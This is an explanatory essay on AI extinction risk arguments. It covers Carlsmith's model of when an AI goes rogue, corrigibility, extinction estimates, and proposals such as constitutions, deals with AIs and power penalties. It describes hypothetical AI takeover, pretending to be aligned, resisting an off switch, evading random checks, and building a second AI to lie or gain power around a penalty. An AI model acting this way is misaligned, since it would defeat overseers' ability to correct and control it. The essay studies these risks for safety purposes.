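As in the chess example, the result of a game can be much clearer than the moves that lead to it. This is a reply to anyone who finds it odd that Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident a superintelligence would kill everyone if nobody can tell what it would want or do. But a reader of Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Belief in Intelligence* noticed that even if you knew the probability of each of Kasparov's moves, you couldn't predict that he would beat a weak player unless you also knew that he was trying to win. In a pinball machine, by contrast, the chances of the ball going left or right at each point are enough to prove that it will reach the bottom.

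We don't know a superintelligence's goal, or whether its success would require our deaths. Chess is different because we know both players' goals, and one player wins only if the other loses. Yudkowsky argues that we could still learn something from an alien machine without knowing its purpose. If it had superconducting cables, for example, we could guess that they carried energy efficiently. In the same way, we might expect an AI with an unknown goal to gather energy. But we couldn't predict from this alone what would happen to the people living nearby.

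To be confident of extinction, we need something that leads to the same end whatever path the AI takes, as gravity does in the pinball machine. An AI's efforts to gain resources and prevent interference could do this if its goal is open-ended and any concern for people is too weak to matter. The reply therefore holds only if nearly all the goals that training is likely to produce are of this kind. Counting possible goals doesn't establish this, because developers don't draw goals at random.

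We can see how strong the assumption must be by dividing goals into two groups. Let f be the probability that an AI powerful enough to take over has a goal of the dangerous kind. Then

P(extinction) = f × P(extinction | dangerous goal) + (1 − f) × P(extinction | other goal)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that extinction is 99 per cent likely if the AI has a dangerous goal and 10 per cent likely if it has any other. If the chance of a dangerous goal, f, is 60 per cent, the chance of extinction is about 63 per cent. For extinction to be 95 per cent likely, f would have to be more than 95 per cent. Not knowing how the AI would kill people hardly affects the result, because the 99 per cent already includes our confidence that it would find a way. But uncertainty about its goal lowers f, so the chess example applies to only one of the four sources of unpredictability.

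The reply also depends on the AI pursuing its goal consistently. If its behaviour is mostly random, it is more like RandomBlue than Deep Blue, and we can infer little about the result from its skill at individual steps. One participant in the discussion of RobertM's critique points out that an AI might not need to be very consistent, because a large enough advantage in intelligence could make up for some inconsistency.

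Another participant makes a more modest claim that depends less on the details. If you live next to an ant colony and are far more capable than the ants, their views about how things should be won't matter for long. This is a good argument that people would lose control of the future to a superintelligence with its own opinions about it, but a weaker argument for extinction, since plenty of ants live undisturbed on land that people own.

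### Estimates of extinction

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Financial Express reports that this was not Anthropic's official position and that Hubinger considers the risk from present models low.

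Many estimates are much lower. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, with no time limit. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, have mostly given estimates below 1 per cent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, their median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent. One reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimated a 2.6 per cent chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone.

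| Who made the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years from 2026 | Over 10% |
| AI researchers (median) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| Sceptical reviewer | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | No limit | 2.6% |
| Superforecasters (median) | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Greenblatt | Extinction, if misaligned AI takes over | Within 300 years of takeover | About 25% |

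Greenblatt's figure can't be compared directly with the others, because it assumes that a takeover has already happened. The other forecasts cover different periods, which makes some of the disagreement harder to see. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1 per cent a year, and at that rate the total by 2100 would be about 54 per cent. Hubinger didn't claim this, and the risk might be concentrated in the years when the first superintelligence appears. But the gap between his view and the superforecasters' is still much larger than the gap between their headline figures.

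The reviewer's estimate comes from multiplying the chances of five things going wrong. He gives a 90 per cent chance that developers build superintelligent agents, 30 per cent that ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned, and 30 per cent that better methods fail too. He then gives a 40 per cent chance that people don't shut AI down after a failed early attempt at something terrible, and 80 per cent that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone:

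0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

The result depends heavily on these inputs. If every step had an 80 per cent chance of going wrong, the result would be 33 per cent, and at 90 per cent it would be 59 per cent. The probability for each step must also assume that the earlier steps have already gone wrong. If ordinary training has failed, for example, alignment is probably harder than people thought, so better methods are more likely to fail as well. Ignoring this makes the result too low. AI Impacts also warns that people who are asked several separate questions about AI may express their overall level of pessimism in every answer, in which case multiplying or comparing the answers would add very little information.

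Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told the news agency AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific". He is right that they do not come from data on similar cases. No one can check them in the usual way either, by seeing whether events given a 10 per cent chance happen about a tenth of the time, because no one would survive an extinction to record it. But refusing to give a number doesn't make the risk small, and Abbass's own statement that the situation is still controllable is a forecast with no better measurements behind it.

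Other critics question the motives behind the warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help AI companies recruit certain people. Some sceptics think the warnings also attract investors by making the technology seem powerful. These motives could inflate risk estimates from people inside the companies, but the arguments could still be right.

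A forecaster's record on questions that already have answers is a better guide, though here it doesn't clearly favour either side. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* describes Yudkowsky's career as guided by a series of dramatic and confident beliefs about technology and its risks, and its author came to think less of his record. Superforecasters have badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Neither side has been tested on what a highly capable AI does when its training has gone wrong, which is the most important question here. Repeating the experiments of Hägele and colleagues on newer models, including some deliberately trained on flawed rewards, would provide evidence about that long before anyone could score a forecast of extinction.

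## Do safe AI motivations have to be human-like?

If training gives a superintelligence motives that nobody would have chosen, the danger depends partly on what people rely on those motives to do. Carlsmith makes this point in his November 2025 essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using two terms from Yudkowsky. A sovereign AI has values that people trust enough to let it act without human correction, while a corrigible AI accepts correction and shutdown even though its values are imperfect.

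Carlsmith accepts that strange motives would be fatal in a sovereign AI that optimised the long-term future as hard as it could, because value is fragile under that much optimisation. But he doesn't think anyone should try to build a sovereign AI. Even one with perfect values would probably take over the world, since power is as useful for good goals as for bad ones. He would rather have AI that follows instructions safely, which he thinks may be much easier to achieve. Such an AI has to refuse to seize power in the situations it actually meets, with the abilities it has at the time, but it doesn't have to want the same future as we do.

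Carlsmith calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, whether or not any human has them. An AI that maximised paperclips, in exactly our sense of the word, would have human-like motives and could still kill everyone. So human-like motives aren't enough for safety, and he argues that they aren't necessary either. An AI with strange motives might follow its instructions even when it had a real chance of seizing power. Or it might do something bizarre instead of trying to gain power, which would make it less useful but not deadly.

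### An employee who could steal $10 million

In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith sets out when it would be rational for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in ways its developers did not intend. His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false identity. Her decision depends on her chance of success and on four other factors:

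- Satisfaction (S) is how much she likes her best honest option, which is to keep doing her job.
- Ambition (A) is how much she wants $10 million to spend in a life on the run.
- Inhibition (I) is how much she dislikes what she would have to do to get it, such as lying and stealing.
- Failure aversion (F) is how much she wants to avoid what happens if she fails, such as going to prison.

Carlsmith doesn't attach numbers to these, but a rough formula shows how they interact. If p is her chance of success, she will steal if

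p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Let her satisfaction be 20, her ambition 100 and her failure aversion 80.

| Situation | Chance of success | Inhibition | Value of trying | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 50% | 40 | −10 | Keeps her job |
| She finds a method that troubles her less | 50% | 5 | 7.5 | Keeps her job |
| Success is almost certain | 99% | 40 | 58.6 | Steals |
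| Success is almost certain, but she has much stronger scruples | 99% | 90 | 9.1 | Keeps her job |

Her ambition is the same in every row. If success were almost certain and she had no scruples, an ambition of just over 21 would be enough to make her steal.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover assumes a situation like that one, in which a superintelligence can take over easily and in many different ways. Such an AI hardly needs to worry about failure and can probably find a method that its inhibitions allow, so even a weak ambition would be enough to motivate a takeover. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence will be in this position, especially if AI improves very quickly. But other capable AI systems will probably exist by then, and people might use them to restrain it. People would then be vulnerable if the AIs decided to work together.

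Developers can influence whether an AI seeks power by shaping what it wants, which Carlsmith calls motivation control, or what it is able to do, which he calls option control. Societies use both against theft, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. An AI with strange motives might therefore do little harm while it has few routes to power and a lot to lose, but become dangerous once that changes.

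### How an AI might become ambitious

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always want a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI some interest in taking over, but not necessarily enough to make it try, because other factors could outweigh it. He also questions whether an AI with alien motives must have many of them, since it might care only about some odd version of reward.

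He takes more seriously the possibility that developers will make AI ambitious on purpose. Companies will want systems that pursue goals over several years, such as making money for a client. But few customers need an AI that cares about the future of the universe, and many useful jobs, such as checking other AIs for suspicious behaviour, don't require long-term goals.

An AI might also pursue a long-term result only because it was instructed to, so its goal would change if the instructions did. Carlsmith compares this to a person who works hard to save children's lives because virtue requires it. He concedes that some AI systems will still need a degree of ambition to be useful, and so will also need strong inhibitions.

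### Cats, honesty and "schmonesty"

The inhibitions Carlsmith has in mind apply to actions rather than outcomes. The AI checks whether each possible action follows its instructions and rejects those that don't. For example, it would obey an order to shut down, even though shutting down would prevent it from following any later instructions.

This makes refusal resemble image classification. Carlsmith compares an AI that identifies which pictures contain cats and chooses one of them to an AI that identifies which options fit a common-sense reading of its instructions and chooses one of those. Classifiers handle unfamiliar pictures well, even though they make mistakes humans wouldn't, so he expects instruction-following to generalize about as well, provided that the training data is accurate and the AI isn't deceiving its developers. Both conditions are demanding, and he adds that an AI capable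 of destroying the world should meet a far higher standard of reliability.

An AI with a slightly wrong concept of a cat can still sort photographs well enough, but if it searched for the most cat-like image possible, it might end up with something no human would recognise. A sovereign AI would do that kind of search for the best possible future, using its concept of a good future, whereas a corrigible AI would use its concept of a forbidden action only to rule actions out. Carlsmith acknowledges that the evidence about cats is unclear, since current models produce a reasonable picture of a cat when people ask them to draw the maximally cat-like image.

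He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI would still be safe if the two concepts agreed wherever it mattered. People's ideas of honesty also differ. If Bob and Sally agree about nearly all everyday cases and you trust Sally to be honest in an unusual one, a small difference between their ideas is not enough reason to expect Bob to lie.

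This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks any difference from human concepts must be fatal, but it doesn't show how often AI and human concepts would agree in the cases that matter. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that long-term values are fragile, but no similar argument about corrigibility. His evidence that corrigibility might be robust is that current assistants follow instructions fairly well in unfamiliar situations, though almost none of those situations gave them a real chance to seize power.

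### A permitted route to a forbidden result

An AI with a long-term goal searches for plans and can use any dangerous one that its filter misses, whereas an image classifier doesn't search for pictures that will fool it. For example, an AI that refuses to lie might find a way to take over by saying only true things. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem.

The more plans an AI considers, the more likely it is to find a dangerous one that its filter wrongly approves. Suppose the filter approves one in every million dangerous plans. An AI that considers ten dangerous plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one that passes, while an AI that considers ten million would find about ten on average. The AI could then choose a dangerous plan without trying to cheat, just by picking the most effective plan that passes.

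An AI with human-like scruples could still find a way to take over that its scruples allowed. Carlsmith notes that the classic argument predicts this even of an AI with ideal human morals. But if an AI's scruples are strange, people will find it harder to guess what those scruples fail to rule out.

Making the scruples stronger can cause other difficulties. An AI that gives honesty limited weight could still lie for a large enough prize, but one that gives it absolute priority might become obsessed with reducing the tiniest chance that anything it says counts as a lie. An AI with several absolute rules might also face a choice in which every option breaks one. Carlsmith therefore favours limited weights, which developers would have to balance carefully. The scruples must also cover any AI that the first one builds, or an honest AI could create a dishonest one to lie for it.

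Some researchers have hoped that an AI would accept correction if it were unsure what people wanted. But it could find out in ways people would hate, such as scanning their brains, and it might stop accepting correction once it was sure.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that developers can write instructions that avoid the worst gaps. They might be able to describe corrigible behaviour in general terms instead of listing every forbidden act, and they could ask other AI systems to search for loopholes. A commenter on his essay, who is less hopeful, says that a truly corrigible AI was supposed to have no conflict between its plans and its scruples. The commenter expects present training to produce instead a strong drive for results beneath a layer of rules.

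### The first time it matters

Developers can safely test whether an AI refuses power only when it has no real chance of getting it. If it later gets a real chance, it has to refuse the first time. Carlsmith divides the work into four steps:

1. Train the AI to follow instructions in safe situations.
2. Make sure that it isn't pretending to be aligned in them.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over to new situations, until there is good reason to trust it in dangerous ones.
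4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

Alien motives make the second and third steps harder. A strange long-term goal could give the AI a reason to pretend. Even if it didn't, people would find it harder to predict how the AI would apply its unfamiliar concepts in a new case.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the change from safe to dangerous situations to be enormous, arguing that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might keep the change much smaller. They could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no way of seizing power, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep checking a random sample of its work after release. If the AI couldn't tell which tasks they would check, a dangerous task might look to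 it just like one from its training. Random checks would help less with a rare opportunity, such as a chance to disable the checks.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect corrigibility to fail

As Carlsmith understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is a better aim than sovereign AI for now, but they think attempts to build it will fail. In 2022, Yudkowsky described such an AI as one that doesn't want exactly what we want and yet "somehow fails to kill us", even though taking over would help it get what it wants.

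An agent that maximises a utility function illustrates the difficulty. If it gets 10 points for finishing its task and none for being switched off, it has a reason to stop people from using its off switch. If shutdown earns 12 points, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If shutdown earns exactly 10, the agent is indifferent between the two outcomes, so it has no reason to keep the switch working.

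Yudkowsky also argues that a powerful AI would behave as though it were maximising one consistent utility function, because any other agent would make choices that left it worse off. For example, someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with. An agent that refuses to tell one lie now, even though it knows it will tell several later, may seem similarly inconsistent.

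Carlsmith replies that such an agent can rank its options consistently at any moment, even if its ranking changes over time. Any losses it did suffer might be too small for training to remove the scruple. He points out that charisma and energy seem to matter far more to a person's success than immunity to tricks like the one with the fruit.

This answers the abstract argument well, but a more practical one remains. An AI can usually make more money if it is willing to break the law and isn't caught, so an AI trying hard to make money has a reason to look for ways around its unwillingness to break the law. Carlsmith also takes seriously the idea that advanced minds may tend to pursue their own ends and resist being obedient tools.

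He admits that relying on smarter-than-human AI systems with alien drives to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous". He thinks it might work, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it almost certainly won't, but he shares their alarm that anyone would need to try it. He proposes getting help with alignment research from AI systems of intermediate ability, then moving quickly to methods that don't depend on alien motives. The plan therefore depends heavily on how much useful research such systems can do before they become too dangerous to use.

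### Giving AI human-like social motives

One alternative is to make an AI's motives less alien. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* discusses why an AI might behave well only until it had absolute power. Alexander asks why it wouldn't take ethical rules to heart, as most children do. He wonders whether evolution prepared children to treat reward and punishment as moral lessons. Yudkowsky answers that everything Alexander has named goes wrong at once.

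Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has tried to work out what gives people their social motives and whether programmers could copy it in an AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers a hypothetical AI that learns much as the human brain does, but whose programmers decide what it finds rewarding. He focuses on two human drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that someone we like or admire thinks well of us, and it develops into pride and a stable self-image.

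Sympathy alone could be disastrous, because a powerful AI that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes that a desire for approval would counteract this by making the AI proud to be honest, follow social norms and respect what others want. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

Byrnes examines three ways in which the plan could fail:

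- The AI might care about the wrong things. It could ignore people as we ignore bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.
- Honesty might depend on a small chance that someone will find out. A superintelligence could lie without that risk, or alter people's brains so that they adored it.
- The wish for happiness might gradually defeat the wish to behave well. The AI could follow society's norms while slowly changing them until they allowed what it wanted.

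He thinks pride may be sturdier than fear of exposure. He says his own scrupulous honesty grew out of a dislike of being confused, and suggests building an AI that comes to value honesty in the same way. He admits that the mechanism looks convoluted and that he doesn't know how strong each drive should be.

The only evidence for this plan comes from humans, and it is mixed, because power has corrupted some people and left others fairly humble. Nobody can test the whole plan until someone builds the kind of AI that Byrnes has in mind. The plan addresses alien content by giving the AI motives that we share, and alien generalisation by giving those motives a source similar to ours. But the AI would still lack a human body and childhood, and it might have no equals, so the same drives could have different results than they do in people.

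### Writing values down

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on written explanations than on human-like drives. It describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and mostly gives reasons instead of fixed rules. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight during the present period of AI development, even where Claude's own ethical judgement might favour doing so. Claude may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but should not resist legitimate attempts to correct it or shut it down.

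The constitution thus calls for both goal alignment (doing what people ask) and value alignment (holding good principles), a distinction Pachocki makes. Carlsmith's safe instruction-following is mostly goal alignment. Pachocki thinks goal alignment has been extremely useful in practice, but when he talks about the long-term importance of alignment research, he means value alignment. He wants an AI to act with "honesty and integrity, and love for humanity".

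Each kind can make up for a weakness in the other. Instructions may be unclear, conflict with one another or come from someone with terrible aims, so an AI needs values to fall back on. But if it acted on its own values with unlimited power and no correction, those values would have to be almost exactly right. An AI that acts as a conscientious objector avoids both dangers, provided it objects only by refusing.

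This approach has much more practical evidence behind it than Byrnes's, because companies already use it. According to Pachocki, rewarding models for following such a document can work very well in the average case and is a core part of how developers make modern assistants. The attack on Hugging Face shows that the approach can still fail.

A constitution addresses alien content directly by stating which values the AI should have. If a model has already learned many kinds of character from human writing, as the persona selection model suggests, the constitution may only need to select and refine a good one. A constitution is less reliable against alien generalisation, because adding more text would help only if the model interpreted it as people do.

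### Giving an AI what it wants

Some strange motives might be harmless if developers satisfied them. For example, training might produce an AI that strongly wants a high score on each task and doesn't care what happens afterwards. If it can get that score only by hiding its mistakes, it has a reason to deceive its developers. The developers could instead promise it nearly the full score every time unless they catch it undermining them, plus a small bonus for good work.

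In Carlsmith's terms, this increases the AI's satisfaction. It also gives the AI more to lose if an attempt to seize power fails. Let a full score be worth 1 to the AI, and let the developers promise 0.99 for cooperating. If the AI thinks there is a probability c that they will keep their promise, it will prefer to cooperate as long as its chance of a successful takeover is below

0.99 × c

If an AI is 90 per cent sure it can trust the developers, it will cooperate unless it thinks a takeover is more than about 89 per cent likely to succeed. If it is only 50 per cent sure, the threshold falls to about 50 per cent. Developers who lied to their AI systems in experiments could therefore make this method much less effective.

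They would also have to find out what the AI wants. They could offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble for something better, and see how large the payment has to be before the AI chooses it. In two informal trials, Claude Opus 4.6 denied having preferences of this kind, though in one of them it accepted an offer to donate money to charity. These trials are very weak evidence about whether the method would work on an AI that did have such preferences.

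The approach addresses alien desires only when they are modest. If an AI mostly wanted high scores but also slightly wanted long-term power, the desire for power could influence its behavior more once it had its scores. A satisfied AI might also work less hard. And if an AI became so powerful that it was nearly certain of success, even a generous and trustworthy offer would not be enough.

### Penalising changes in power

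Developers could also discourage an AI from gaining power whatever its goals are. Turner, whose theorem concerns the tendency of optimal agents to keep their options open, and his colleagues proposed a method called attainable utility preservation. It gives the AI a list of extra goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. Before each action, it estimates how well it could achieve each of them if it took the action, and how well if it did nothing. In words, the formula is

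score = reward for the task − penalty weight × average change in ability to achieve the extra goals

Gains and losses in the AI's abilities both count as changes. One plan might earn 8 points and change those abilities by 1 on average, while another seizes a power station, earns 12 points and changes them by 30. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the first plan scores 7.5 and the second scores −3, so the AI would choose the first even though the second does better at the task.

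The extra goals don't have to include anything people care about. Acquiring energy or computers would affect the AI's ability to achieve most goals, even goals chosen at random. The method tries to limit the damage an AI can do without first giving it the right values, so it is aimed mainly at alien content.

Turner and his colleagues tested the method in simple simulated worlds. In one, an agent had to reach its goal without pushing a box into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck. In a larger game with many moving patterns, agents using a single randomly generated extra goal disturbed their surroundings less and still completed their tasks. These results show that the penalty can work when programmers build it into the agent's score and the agent can estimate the effects of its actions fairly well.

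A superintelligence would have many more ways to get around the penalty. It might build a second machine that gained power for it while its own abilities seemed unchanged, much as an honest AI could build another AI that lies. How well the penalty works also depends on its weight and on what counts as doing nothing, which is hard to define for an AI that already runs a power grid. If developers used the penalty only to train a neural network, they would still have to find out whether the network had learned to avoid gaining power or only to avoid the particular changes the penalty measured.
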